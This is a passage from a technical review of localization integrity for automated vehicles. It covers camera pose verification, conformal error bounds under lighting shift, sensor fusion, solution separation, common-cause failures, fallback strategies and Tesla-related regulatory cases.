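A simpler aim is to predict whether a position is good enough, without bounding its error. The number of agreeing matches does not reliably predict this. *Can You Trust Your Pose?* (2020) shows a photograph with 1,247 matches that agree on a camera position 13.6 metres from the true one.

Claxton, Malone and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates*, trained a small network to predict whether a robot's estimated position is within tolerance, which was 0.5 metres indoors and 1 metre outdoors. The robot finds the most similar image in its map and adopts the position where that image was taken. The network receives 192 statistics about the comparison, such as how the similarity scores are spread over the map. Training penalized accepting a wrong match more than rejecting a right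 one.

When the robot travelled to a goal, rejecting suspect matches cut its average error at the finish from 9.8 to 3.1 metres and raised the success rate from 41% to 55%. In a second experiment, the robot estimated its position by taking the best accepted match from the last 1.5 metres and adding the distance travelled since. The share of its positions within tolerance rose from about 97% to 99%. These gains are useful for a robot moving at half a metre per second, but one accepted position in a hundred was still outside tolerance.

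*Reference-Induced Consensus for Selective Posed-Reference Visual Localization* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead computes a separate pose from each of eight map photographs, then scores how far the poses differ and how well the image supports them. When a failed localization was compared with a successful one, the better of these scores ranked the failure as less reliable in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the dataset. The margin by which the best map photograph beat the second best did so in only 52% to 55% of cases, where chance would give 50%. In the hardest setting, one level of a metro station, the system could compute the full score for only 47% of images and would reject the rest.

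Such a score only ranks positions by risk. To get a numerical risk from it, engineers have to calibrate it on data, and the calibration has the same limits as conformal prediction.

### When the light differs from the calibration data

Conformal prediction requires the calibration data and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. As Zeng and colleagues note, wrong matches only widen the bound, provided they arise in the same way in calibration and in use. A change in light alters how often wrong matches occur, so it can violate exchangeability.

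In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) calibrated Yang and Pavone's method on computer-generated images of a satellite, with a target coverage of 90%. They then tested it on laboratory photographs of a model, some taken in diffuse light and some under a direct lamp that caused reflections and lens flare. In some failures, no pose fitted all the circles, which serves as a warning, but in the others the software returned a plausible set of poses that did not include the true one.

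| Test light | Calibration images | True pose covered | Failure with warning | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Computer-generated | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Direct | Computer-generated | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Diffuse | Translated | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Direct | Translated | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

For the lower two rows, they used a network to make the calibration images look like the photographs. The true poses stay valid because only the appearance changes. This restored the coverage, but in the examples they show, the typical circle grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. They had also trained the network on the test photographs, though without their poses. A car maker could translate daytime calibration images into night ones this way, but only for kinds of light it has already photographed.

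Chenni and colleagues also give a limit on the damage. If $P$ is the distribution of scores in calibration and $Q$ the one in use, then

$$P(\text{pose covered})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. With a target of 90%, a difference of 0.01 hardly matters. With a permitted risk of 10⁻⁸, it could make the real risk a million times too high. Engineers cannot measure $d_{TV}$ without true poses for images in the new light, and to measure it that finely they would need an enormous number of them.

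### A hundred million independent samples

Even in unchanging light, the number of calibration samples limits how low a failure rate the method can guarantee. With 199 samples and a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, the formula sets the bound at the 200th smallest error, which does not exist, so the bound is infinite. In general, $n$ samples cannot give a finite bound for failure rates below $1/(n+1)$. A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ needs about a hundred million samples, and the bound is then the largest error among them. For a system with rare but large errors, such as *ImLoc*, that bound would be far too large to use.

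A car recording ten images a second collects a hundred million in 116 days of driving. But neighbouring frames are not independent, and Yang and Pavone warn that frames from a single video usually violate exchangeability. They used images from viewpoints spread evenly around the objects, with at most one image from each. *Physics-Informed Learning for Robust Acoustic Localization with Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), which is about locating sounds, handles the same problem by counting each position as one sample, however many detections it produced.

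The requirement for driverless cars is set per hour, so the natural sample is the worst moment of one hour. Collecting a hundred million such samples would take an impractical amount of driving, which is also the problem with any safety claim based on testing alone. Ten thousand independent samples would support a risk of about 10⁻⁴, which could still be useful if a separate check catches nearly all the remaining errors.

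### Grouping, reweighting and detecting unfamiliar images

Engineers can calibrate separately for day, dusk and night, so that easy daytime images do not offset failures at night. The sample limit then applies to each group. With three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, 9,000 samples leave an average of 1,000 per group, enough for a risk of 0.1%. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports the same difficulty with calibrating each class of object separately. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) avoids fixed groups when predicting a vehicle's motion by relying on earlier scenes that look similar to the present one, though the data must still contain such scenes.

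Reweighting gives more influence to calibration samples that resemble current driving. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested this on measurements of aircraft wing noise. When they changed the mix of test cases, coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting restored it to 90.8%. They knew the correct weights because they had created the change themselves, whereas a car maker would have to estimate them. The method also assumes that the same kind of image produces the same errors as before.

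Weighting also reduces the effective number of samples, which Tibshirani and colleagues estimate as

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is how much more common an image like sample $i$ is in use than in calibration. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration images show night, but the car drives at night half the time. Each night image then gets a weight of 50 and each daytime image about 0.5, so the 10,000 samples are worth about 400. For a night image, the bound becomes infinite at any permitted risk below about 0.5%. If the calibration data contain no night images at all, there is nothing to reweight.

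The remaining option is to detect unfamiliar images and withhold the position estimate. Zangeneh and colleagues train a model that estimates how likely an image is given the network's training data, and treat unlikely images as a sign of high uncertainty. But the detector also makes errors. If 1% of images come from unfamiliar light and the bound fails in a fifth of them, the detector may miss only one unfamiliar image in 200,000 to keep the risk at 10⁻⁸ per image. To demonstrate that, engineers would need hundreds of thousands of independent images from conditions they had not foreseen.

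## Combining the camera with satellite, inertial, lidar and radar measurements

A camera alone cannot detect an error that all its landmarks share, and engineers cannot calibrate its error bound for lighting conditions they have never recorded. A sensor that measures position differently can reveal both a shared error and a wrong bound, as long as it doesn't fail at the same time as the camera.

### What each sensor adds and when it fails

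A GNSS receiver finds its position without a map by measuring its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. Tall buildings can block the direct signal and let only a reflection through, which makes the measured distance too long. Tunnels block the signals completely. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, used recordings from a part of Hong Kong where buildings hide nearly 70% of the sky. About 35 satellites were high enough to use, but the software could use only 12 on average and had no position for 231 of the 1,493 seconds.

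Inertial and wheel sensors work in tunnels and in the dark, but they measure only movement, so their errors accumulate. A constant error $a$ in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of $\tfrac12at^2$ after a time $t$. An error of 0.02 metres per second squared grows to 1 metre in 10 seconds and to 36 metres in a minute. The error of wheel sensors grows with distance travelled, and a wheel that spins on ice makes them overestimate that distance.

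Lidar supplies its own light and measures distances to within centimetres, but it needs distinctive shapes to locate the car. In a smooth tunnel, the scan looks the same from every point along the road, so lidar can determine the car's sideways position but not its forward position. Heavy rain, snow and fog scatter the laser pulses. Radar works well in fog and rain, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), but its resolution is coarser than that of a camera or lidar. A radar with an angular resolution of 2 degrees cannot separate two posts 50 metres away if they stand less than about 1.7 metres apart.

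Adding a coarse sensor to a precise one barely improves accuracy. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) describes a system that tracked a car with a roadside radar and another vehicle's lidar. The radar added little accuracy while the lidar was fully available. This is expected, because if the standard deviation of the error is 0.10 metres for lidar and 0.50 metres for radar, it is 0.098 metres for the best combination of the two. But the radar could expose a lidar error of 3 metres, so it can help integrity more than accuracy.

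### Loose and tight fusion

In loose fusion, each sensor system computes its own position, and a filter combines the results. In tight fusion, the raw measurements go into one calculation, so the distances to two satellites still help even though they can't determine a position by themselves.

A Kalman filter can do either. After each prediction from the motion sensors, it enlarges the uncertainty to allow for drift. When a measurement arrives, it moves the estimate part of the way towards it. In one dimension, the update is

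$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad \hat x=\bar x+K\,(z-\bar x),\qquad P_{new}=(1-K)\,P$$

where $\bar x$ is the predicted position, $P$ its variance, $z$ the measured position and $R$ the variance of the measurement. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.30 metres and the camera position one of 0.10. Then $K$ is 0.9. If the two disagree by 0.20 metres, the estimate moves by 0.18, and its new standard deviation is 0.095 metres.

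A good prediction also helps the software match landmarks correctly. *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU* (2023) describes a filter that updates its prediction from inertial data 10 to 20 times between lidar scans. At each scan, it considers every way of pairing the detected landmarks with the mapped ones and chooses the pairing that best fits the prediction. The laboratory test used six landmarks, which allow 720 pairings. The method also computes a bound on the integrity risk, which most fusion systems don't do, and includes the chance of a wrong pairing in that bound.

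A factor graph keeps the poses of the last several seconds instead of only the latest one. For each new moment, the software adds a pose, links it to the previous pose with the inertial data, and attaches the camera and satellite measurements made at that moment. Each link or measurement is a factor, which contributes one squared residual to a sum. The software then finds all the poses together:

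$$\hat X=\arg\min_X\;\lVert r_0\rVert^2+\sum_k\Big(\lVert r^{mot}_k\rVert^2+\lVert r^{cam}_k\rVert^2+\lVert r^{sat}_k\rVert^2\Big)$$

$X$ is the set of all poses in the window, and $r^{mot}_k$, $r^{cam}_k$ and $r^{sat}_k$ are the motion, camera and satellite residuals at moment $k$, each divided by its expected noise. When the oldest pose leaves the window, the software condenses that pose's contribution into the term $r_0$. If the wheels slip and the camera detects a pole two seconds later, the graph can correct both the current pose and the poses in between, whereas an ordinary Kalman filter corrects only the current pose.

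Tight fusion is more accurate than loose fusion when the measurements are good, but more likely to fail when they are bad. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FAST-LIVGO*, combined lidar, camera, inertial and satellite data in one Kalman filter and tested it on recordings from a ground robot. On two outdoor routes with a clear sky, the errors were 0.11 and 0.13 metres, about half those of the same system without satellite data. On two dark routes with blocked satellite signals, the filter diverged unless it first rejected outliers. With outlier rejection, its errors were 0.34 and 0.27 metres, slightly worse than without satellite data. A looser system did not diverge on these routes, but had errors of 1.85 and 3.62 metres.

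Their filter normally rejects satellite measurements that disagree with the position predicted from lidar, camera and inertial data. When lidar and camera provide little information, it skips this test and accepts every satellite measurement that passes the receiver's own checks. This prevents drift in an open square, but between tall buildings with blank walls it removes a check when the satellite signals are least reliable.

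### Giving less weight to a failing sensor

Saleh and colleagues note that most fusion systems give each sensor a fixed or roughly chosen level of confidence, although its reliability changes with the surroundings. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Fusion*, instead compute a score for each sensor at regular intervals. For the camera, it is

$$D=w_f\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{N}{N_{ref}}\big)\Big)+w_g(1-G)+w_r\min\big(1,\tfrac{\bar e}{\tau}\big)$$

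where $N$ is the number of tracked features, $N_{ref}$ a normal number, $G$ a measure of how evenly they are spread over the image, $\bar e$ their mean residual and $\tau$ the largest acceptable one. The weights $w$ add up to one. If the score is too high, the factor graph drops the camera measurements or reduces their weight.

This weighting cut the mean error by 75% in the lidar tests, 41% in the wheel tests and 36% in the camera tests. On one dark route, a ground robot with a camera and inertial sensors had an error of 4.80 metres. Adding wheel sensors reduced it to 1.20 metres, and adding lidar reduced it to 0.08 metres. Lidar and inertial sensors alone also reached 0.08 metres, so the camera made no measurable difference there. In one simulated tunnel, the full system's error was about 2.1 metres, compared with 14.4 metres for a leading lidar and camera system.

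Tian and colleagues calculated these accuracy results after aligning each estimated path with the true one. The alignment removes any constant offset, including one that could put a car in the wrong lane. The score can also fail to detect wrong matches. If a camera matched every window on a façade to its neighbour, the features would still be numerous and well spread, with small residuals, so a system that relied on this score would give the wrong position full weight.

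### Solution separation

The residual test within one camera compares landmarks with one another, whereas solution separation compares whole positions.

The software computes one position $\hat x_0$ from all sensors and then, for each sensor $m$, another position $\hat x_{-m}$ that leaves this sensor out. If the camera is wrong, the position without the camera is still sound, and the gap between the two positions shows how far the camera has pulled the combined estimate away. Because noise also causes small gaps, the software raises an alarm only when a gap exceeds a threshold $T_m$. The true position $x$ satisfies

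$$|\hat x_0-x|\;\le\;|\hat x_0-\hat x_{-m}|+|\hat x_{-m}-x|$$

Without an alarm, the gap is at most $T_m$. The last term contains only noise if the remaining sensors are sound. The bound for a fault in sensor $m$ is therefore

$$PL_m=T_m+k_m\,\sigma_{-m}$$

where $\sigma_{-m}$ is the standard deviation of the position without that sensor and $k_m$ is the multiplier that the permitted risk demands. The car doesn't know which sensor might be wrong, so it uses the largest of these bounds.

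Suppose a car gets its sideways position from a camera and a lidar, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, and from corrected GNSS, with a standard deviation of 0.30 metres. Each of the three measurements is wrong with probability 10⁻⁵, independently of the others. The permitted risk is 10⁻⁸, split equally between the four cases in the table, and each comparison may raise one false alarm in 100,000.

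| Case | Largest gap without an alarm | Standard deviation of the remaining position | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0.07 m | 0.41 m |
| Camera wrong | 0.29 m | 0.09 m | 0.62 m |
| Lidar wrong | 0.29 m | 0.09 m | 0.62 m |
| GNSS wrong | 0.07 m | 0.07 m | 0.32 m |

The protection level is 0.62 metres, nine times the standard deviation of the combined position. That is small enough for a full-size car on a freeway, where Reid and colleagues set the limit at 0.66 metres, but not on a local street. Without the lidar, the protection level rises to about 2.3 metres. The camera is as accurate as before, but the protection level has to hold even when the camera is wrong, which leaves only GNSS. A second precise sensor therefore reduces the protection level far more than it improves accuracy.

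A fault probability of 10⁻⁵ is optimistic for a camera. If one camera position in a hundred were wrong, the camera and another sensor would both be wrong in about two of every ten million cases, which is twenty times the permitted risk. The software would then also have to account for two simultaneous faults, and the error bound with all three sensors would grow to about 1.9 metres.

Hu and colleagues apply the method to individual satellites, satellite systems such as GPS or Galileo, and pairs of these. Instead of splitting the risk equally, they solve for the protection level at which all the risks add up to the permitted total:

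$$2\,Q\!\left(\frac{PL-b_0}{\sigma_0}\right)+\sum_m p_m\,Q\!\left(\frac{PL-T_m-b_{-m}}{\sigma_{-m}}\right)=P_{max}$$

Here $Q$ is the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds a given number of standard deviations, $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation with all measurements in use, and $p_m$ is the probability of fault $m$. The terms $b_0$ and $b_{-m}$ allow for constant errors that averaging doesn't remove. When only single faults were covered, the remaining combinations of faults used up 88% of the permitted risk on average. Covering pairs made the risk from the remaining combinations negligible.

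Comparing position estimates with and without a sensor is harder with filters and factor graphs, because their estimates also depend on past measurements. If a satellite's signal has been wrong for ten seconds, removing only its latest measurement leaves the earlier ones in the estimate. The estimate meant to exclude the satellite is then still partly wrong, and the difference between the two estimates is smaller than it should be. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation, because it removes only current measurements. A safer design would run, for each sensor that might fail, a separate filter that never receives that sensor's data.

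### Excluding a faulty sensor

An alarm shows that something is wrong but not always what. If a camera and GNSS disagree by 3 metres, either could be at fault. If a third sensor agrees with one of them, the software can exclude the other and continue.

Excluding a sensor increases the bound even when the exclusion is correct. In the example with three sensors, excluding a faulty camera leaves lidar and GNSS, and the bound rises from 0.62 to about 2.3 metres.

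Excluding the wrong sensor can make the position less accurate. Suppose the camera is off by 1 metre to the right, a reflected satellite signal puts GNSS 0.8 metres off in the same direction, and the lidar is correct. The combined position is wrong by 0.52 metres. The lidar position is farthest from the other two, so the lidar appears to be the faulty sensor, but excluding it increases the error to 0.98 metres. The two remaining positions differ by only 0.20 metres, so comparing them raises no further alarm. With the recomputed bound of 2.3 metres, the car would still reject the position, but a system that kept its old bound would keep using it.

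A complete risk calculation therefore includes the probability of excluding the wrong sensor. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 cases and the software excludes the wrong sensor once in a thousand faults, the risk is 10⁻⁷, ten times the risk allowed for a driverless car. Hu and colleagues omit this term and list it as future work. In their test on open roads, the bounds remained valid at all 30 moments with an early exclusion, but 30 moments are far too few to measure a risk this small.

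In *Robust GPS-Vision Localization via Integrity-Driven Landmark Attention*, Bhamidipati and Gao's software chooses a set of satellites and visual landmarks that gives a small position bound while keeping as many measurements as possible, instead of applying a simple yes-or-no test to each measurement. It must keep a minimum number of each kind, so it cannot discard GNSS or the camera altogether. They tested it on a real city video with simulated GPS data.

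The car needs to be just as careful when it starts using a sensor again. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on road tunnels that reports no experiments, proposes that when the satellite signal returns, the satellite position should agree with the predicted position several times in a row before the car uses it. This check is only as accurate as the prediction. After a kilometre of dead reckoning with 1% drift, the prediction may be off by 10 metres, so a satellite position that is wrong by 8 metres could pass.

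### Experiments with and without error bounds

Bhamidipati and Gao (2019), in *SLAM-based Integrity Monitoring Using GPS and Fish-eye Camera*, pointed a fish-eye camera at the sky from a car in Champaign, Illinois. The camera tracks the car's movement against the skyline and also shows which satellites are behind buildings, so that the software can give their signals less weight. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *IM-GIV*, combined satellite, inertial and camera data in a factor graph. They added artificial faults to a recording from a sports field, including a 15-metre error in the distance to one satellite and a 5-pixel shift in every visual measurement.

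The table compares these tests with the 2026 work. Errors are root-mean-square values, except for IM-GIV, which gives mean errors.

| Work | Sensors | Test | Position error | Mean horizontal or overall protection level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhamidipati and Gao | GPS, fish-eye camera | 100-second drive | 8.8 m | 6.5 m |
| Tian and colleagues, IM-GIV | GNSS, inertial, camera | Sports field | 0.64–0.67 m | 2.76–5.49 m |
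| Hu and colleagues | GNSS, inertial | 22 km of open roads | 7.9 m | 12.9 m |
| Hu and colleagues | GNSS, inertial | 4.5 km among tall buildings | 5.0 m | 26.0 m |
| Tian and colleagues, Ultra-Fusion | Lidar, camera, inertial, wheels | Robot in the dark | 0.08 m | None |
| Chen and colleagues, FAST-LIVGO | GNSS, lidar, camera, inertial | Robot in the dark | 0.27–0.34 m | None |

Adding the fish-eye camera nearly halved the 16.2-metre error of GPS alone and reduced the mean protection level, the bound on the error, from 10.5 to 6.5 metres. Given the reported standard deviation of 1.73 metres, the mean error with the camera was about 8.6 metres. This is larger than the mean protection level, so the bound must have failed during at least part of the drive. One likely reason is that it covered only the faults the software had detected and had no separate term for noise.

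In the IM-GIV test, the error never exceeded the bounds, and the bounds stayed below the alert limit of 6 metres. But that limit is wider than a freeway lane, and satellite reception on the field was good. The mean bound depended on which sensors were assumed to be faulty. Because the faulty sensors would not be known on the road, a car would have to use the largest bound.

The bound also never failed in the two Hong Kong drives, but the errors change slowly, so neighbouring samples add almost no independent evidence. Hu and colleagues estimate that their horizontal results are equivalent to only 24 independent samples on the open roads and 44 among the tall buildings. By the usual rule for tests without failures, these sample sizes imply with 95% confidence that the bound fails in fewer than about 1 in 8 cases on the open roads and 1 in 15 among the buildings. With an alert limit of 15 metres,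 the position was available 88% of the time on the open roads and 21% among the buildings.

The larger error on the open roads came mostly from a constant offset of about 7 metres to the north, probably caused by the atmosphere. Inertial sensors couldn't remove it because they measure only movement. A camera with a map could have corrected it, although neither drive tested this.

### When sensors fail together

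The case for a second sensor rests on multiplication. If two sensors each fail undetected in one hour in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10⁸ hours. This matches the requirement for a driverless car, although neither sensor comes close to it alone. But if a share $\beta$ of the failures has a common cause, the probability is

$$P(\text{both fail})\approx\beta\,p+p^2$$

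where $p$ is the failure probability of each sensor. With $\beta$ = 1%, the sensors fail together in about one hour in 10⁶, a hundred times too often. A third sensor would not help if the same cause disabled it too.

The difference may be even larger in practice. Comparing the two positions catches many independent failures, because they rarely produce the same wrong position, but a common cause tends to shift both positions in the same way.

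To keep the common causes within 10⁻⁸, no more than one failure in 10,000 may have one. Engineers can't realistically show this by counting. They would have to observe about 30,000 failures without a single common cause, which takes 300 million hours of driving, as long as testing the combined system directly. They have to look for common causes in the design instead:

- Camera and lidar often use the same map. If a road crew has moved a sign by a metre, both positions can be wrong by the same metre.
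- A bent roof rack can turn the camera and lidar together. Half a degree uses up the whole heading allowance on local streets, and the two sensors still agree.
- A clock error that dates every measurement 50 milliseconds late puts the position 0.7 metres behind the car at 50 km/h. Ultra-Fusion can correct a delay between its lidar and inertial sensors by comparing the rotations they measure, but a delay common to both leaves no difference to find.
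- Camera and lidar matching usually start from the same predicted position. If it is one lane off, both can settle in the wrong lane.

Fusion can also make measurements from different sensors depend on each other. In the fish-eye system, glare that hides the edge of a building would affect both the visual measurements and the weights given to the satellites. Saad Saoud and colleagues raise a similar problem in tunnels, where a fibre-optic cable could track cars by their vibrations. If engineers use camera data to work out where the cable runs, they need a separate reference to find errors shared by the camera and cable measurements. False satellite signals have also misled fused systems.

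Which faults a bound covers can depend on whether the faults are assumed to be independent. In IM-GIV, Tian and colleagues assumed fault probabilities of 10⁻⁵ for a satellite and 10⁻⁴ for the camera. Multiplying these, which treats the faults as independent, gives 10⁻⁹, so they left simultaneous satellite and camera faults out of a risk budget of 10⁻⁷. If 1% of camera faults coincided with a satellite fault, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, ten times the budget. A street of tall glass buildings could plausibly cause both faults together, since glass reflects satellite signals and shows the camera mirror images of landmarks.

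A camera that uses a map shares fewer causes of error with a GNSS receiver than with a lidar that uses the same map. But among Hong Kong's tall buildings, satellite and inertial data gave an average position error bound of 26 metres, which is far too wide to check whether a camera has placed the car in the right lane.

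## What the car does when its position can no longer be trusted

When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the car must stop using the position for any task that needs that limit. Its other options depend on the size of the protection level, the car's speed and whether its cameras still show the road clearly.

### From the alarm to a stop

The localization software must raise an alert within the time to alert. Saad Saoud and colleagues propose a rule for tunnels that also suits other roads. The position is "nominal" while the protection level stays within the alert limit and all checks pass. It is "degraded" if the protection level exceeds the limit or the sensors provide too little information. If the protection level is invalid, for example because of a timing fault, the car goes into "fallback".

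A wide bound on the car's position error is still useful, but only if it is valid. A sideways bound of 1.10 metres is too wide for keeping to a freeway lane, but it is within the 1.57 metres needed to identify the lane. The car can still take the speed limit and the next exit from its map while it steers by the lane lines in its camera image. It can also widen its margins. For example, if the forward bound is 3 metres, it can stop 3 metres early at a hidden stop line.

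Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and reduces motion blur. It doesn't reduce wheel-sensor drift over a given distance, and it increases inertial drift, which grows with time. A constant acceleration error of 0.02 metres per second squared produces a position error of 0.5 metres over 100 metres at 50 km/h, and 2.1 metres over the same distance at 25 km/h.

The table shows how far a car travels in one second, roughly the time an automatic response takes, and in ten seconds, the time allowed for a driver to take over. It assumes dead reckoning with a drift of 1%. The last column shows the sideways error from a constant heading error of half a degree.

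| Speed | Response time | Distance | Error from 1% drift | Sideways error from 0.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1 s | 14 m | 0.14 m | 0.12 m |
| 50 km/h | 10 s | 139 m | 1.4 m | 1.2 m |
| 110 km/h | 1 s | 31 m | 0.31 m | 0.27 m |
| 110 km/h | 10 s | 306 m | 3.1 m | 2.7 m |

These errors add to a bound that has already reached the alert limit. Dead reckoning can therefore cover a one-second response only if the alarm comes early, and it can't keep a car in its lane for ten seconds at either speed. The car has to get its sideways position from something else, usually the painted lines.

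If a driver is supervising, the car asks them to take over. For some systems, regulations set the conditions for this handover. The car still has to steer until the driver takes over, and it needs a plan in case the driver doesn't respond. A driverless car has to stop by itself, preferably on a hard shoulder or in a lay-by. An error of 3 metres along the road hardly matters on a long shoulder, but the car needs working sensors to find the shoulder's edge and check that nobody is parked there.

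### A simple function in reserve

Engineers can rarely prove that a complex localization system always works. In the Simplex architecture, they pair it with a simple, formally verified function and a monitor that switches control to that function whenever it finds a fault. In a car, the simple function might only hold the lane and brake.

The monitor has to switch while the simple function can still bring the car to a safe stop. If that function has only dead reckoning to steer by, a rough condition is

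$$PL+\epsilon\left(v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\right)\le AL$$

where $\epsilon$ is the drift per metre, $v$ the speed, $t_r$ the response time and $a$ the braking deceleration. The bracket is the distance the car covers before it stands still. With 1% drift, a one-second response and braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h needs 46 metres and adds 0.46 metres of error. That is more than the whole 0.44-metre limit for a mid-size car on a local street. At 30 km/h it adds 0.20 metres, so the switch works if the protection level is still below 0.24 metres. On a freeway at 110 km/h, the added error is 1.86 metres against a limit of 0.72, so the simple function can't do without lane lines. The condition treats all drift as sideways error, which is cautious, but it also treats 1% as a maximum, which is not.

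*A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT* (Gomez, Griggio and colleagues) describes a monitor, or safety cage, for a navigation system with an AI component (PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing). One part of the system computes a position from satellites once a second. The other tracks movement five times a second using two cameras and learned features, without matching those features to a stored map. A Kalman filter combines the two, and the safety cage sets how much weight each receives.

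Some of the monitor's rules block a position source completely. The monitor blocks the satellite position when the satellite protection level exceeds a threshold based on the road's width, using a three-second time window. It blocks the visual estimate when the camera image stays frozen for two seconds or the camera doesn't respond for ten. In prolonged low light, the software instead switches to a feature extractor better suited to dark images. If both sources fail their checks, the monitor sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller.

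These time limits are long for a car that depends on its cameras. At 50 km/h it travels 28 metres in two seconds and 139 metres in ten.

If no rule blocks a source, the monitor gives it a weight between 0 and 1. For the cameras, it uses the lowest of three scores, based on the number of features, the time needed to extract them and the estimated uncertainty. The feature score is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-0.5)}}$$

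where $x$ is the current number of features divided by the average over the last ten steps, and $k$ sets how sharply the score falls. If a tunnel entrance suddenly halves the number of features, the score drops to 0.5. But ten steps last only about two seconds. If dusk removes half the features over twenty minutes, $x$ stays close to 1 and this score hardly changes, so detecting a gradual loss requires a fixed minimum as well.

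Gomez and colleagues tested the system in 360 simulated drives, each with one fault in the satellite receiver or the cameras. They computed the root-mean-square position error for every drive.

| System | Median over all drives | Mean | Worst drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources, with monitor | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |
| Both sources, fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23.4 m | 660 m |
| Satellites only | 20.1 m | 62.7 m | 3,140 m |
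| Cameras only | 16.2 m | 68.3 m | 1,094 m |

The monitor helped little in a typical drive but a lot in the worst ones, which are the drives a safety function is meant for. But when Gomez and colleagues took the median error within each drive instead, the worst drive had a median error of 75 metres with the monitor and 23 metres with fixed weights.

The remaining errors are far too large for lane keeping. The system had no inertial sensor, and its combined position has no protection level yet. Gomez and colleagues tuned the monitor's settings on some of the test scenarios, which favours the monitor in the comparison. They report position errors but not how often the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a fault. A car maker would need both rates before connecting such a monitor to the brakes.

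### Needless stops and missed faults

In the earlier RAIM example, the residual test raised one false alarm in 100,000 images, or one every 2.8 hours at ten independent images a second. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have 3,600 false alarms daily. If each one stopped a car, the stops would soon become a hazard themselves.

Raising the test's threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger faults go undetected, so the protection level has to grow. In the example with four landmarks, cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 1,000 raises the threshold from 5.1 to 6.3. With 0.10 metres of noise, this adds only about 4 centimetres to the protection level, and each car would have a false alarm about once every 2,800 hours. The trade-off looks this favourable because the calculation assumes normally distributed noise. Real camera errors include more outliers and would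 cause more alarms.

Engineers can also require several bad images in a row before the car reacts. Waiting for three images delays the reaction by up to 0.3 seconds, or 9 metres at 110 km/h. Glare that disturbs one image usually disturbs the next, so waiting prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect.

Most needless stops would probably come from wide error bounds rather than false alarms. A car that stopped whenever it lacked a usable position could hardly drive among Hong Kong's tall buildings, where the system tested by Hu and colleagues had one only 21% of the time. Assuming less noise would shrink the bounds, but the car would then keep driving through some of the faults they are meant to cover.

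The danger of a needless reaction depends on what the car does. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, closes an investigation of sudden braking in 695,000 Teslas. It lists about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. Stopping completely in a live lane, however, can be fatal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3 cars that stood still on freeways in Florida and Arizona in October 2025, both at night and with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted the crash descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether a false alarm, a real fault or something else stopped the cars. For localization, these cases suggest that a car that loses its precise position but still detects its lane is usually safer if it slows down and continues to the next stopping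 place.

### Avoiding the stretches where localization fails

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds in which an automated driving system is meant to work. A street can have enough landmarks for a camera to match at noon and too few after dark, so "mapped roads, day and night" is too vague a definition. The limits can be more specific, as in these examples for a local street.

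| Condition | Possible limit | When the software checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks detectable in the expected light | At least 10, or 27 if darkness doubles the noise | Before the trip, from the map |
| Gap between position fixes | At most 9 m | Before the trip, from the map |
| Low sun | No driving within 25° of the sun's direction when it is less than 15° high | Before the trip, from the clock and the road's direction |
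| Speed where lane lines are missing | At most 30 km/h | Before the trip and on the road |
| Overexposed, blurred or dark images | Limits set from tests with the same camera | On the road |

The landmark numbers come from the protection-level formula with 0.10 metres of noise. The 9-metre gap follows from a protection level of 0.20 metres at the last fix, a limit of 0.29 metres and 1% drift. The sun angles are only illustrations, and a car maker would have to measure the angles at which its own cameras fail.

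With such limits, the route planner can treat a street as open by day and closed at night. It has to use the light expected when the car reaches each street, since a trip that begins before sunset may end in the dark. It should also make sure the car can reach a stopping place from every permitted stretch. To set the night-time limits, the operator needs night drives, or at least a tested estimate of which landmarks remain detectable at night.

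A planner can predict sunset and the direction of the sun, but not a failed street lamp, a dust cloud or a patch of fog. The limits help in those cases only if the car detects the change while driving.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone while a driver supervises. The US regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or airborne dust has impaired its cameras, and whether it warns the driver early enough. The investigation concerns the detection of degraded cameras, not localization against a map.

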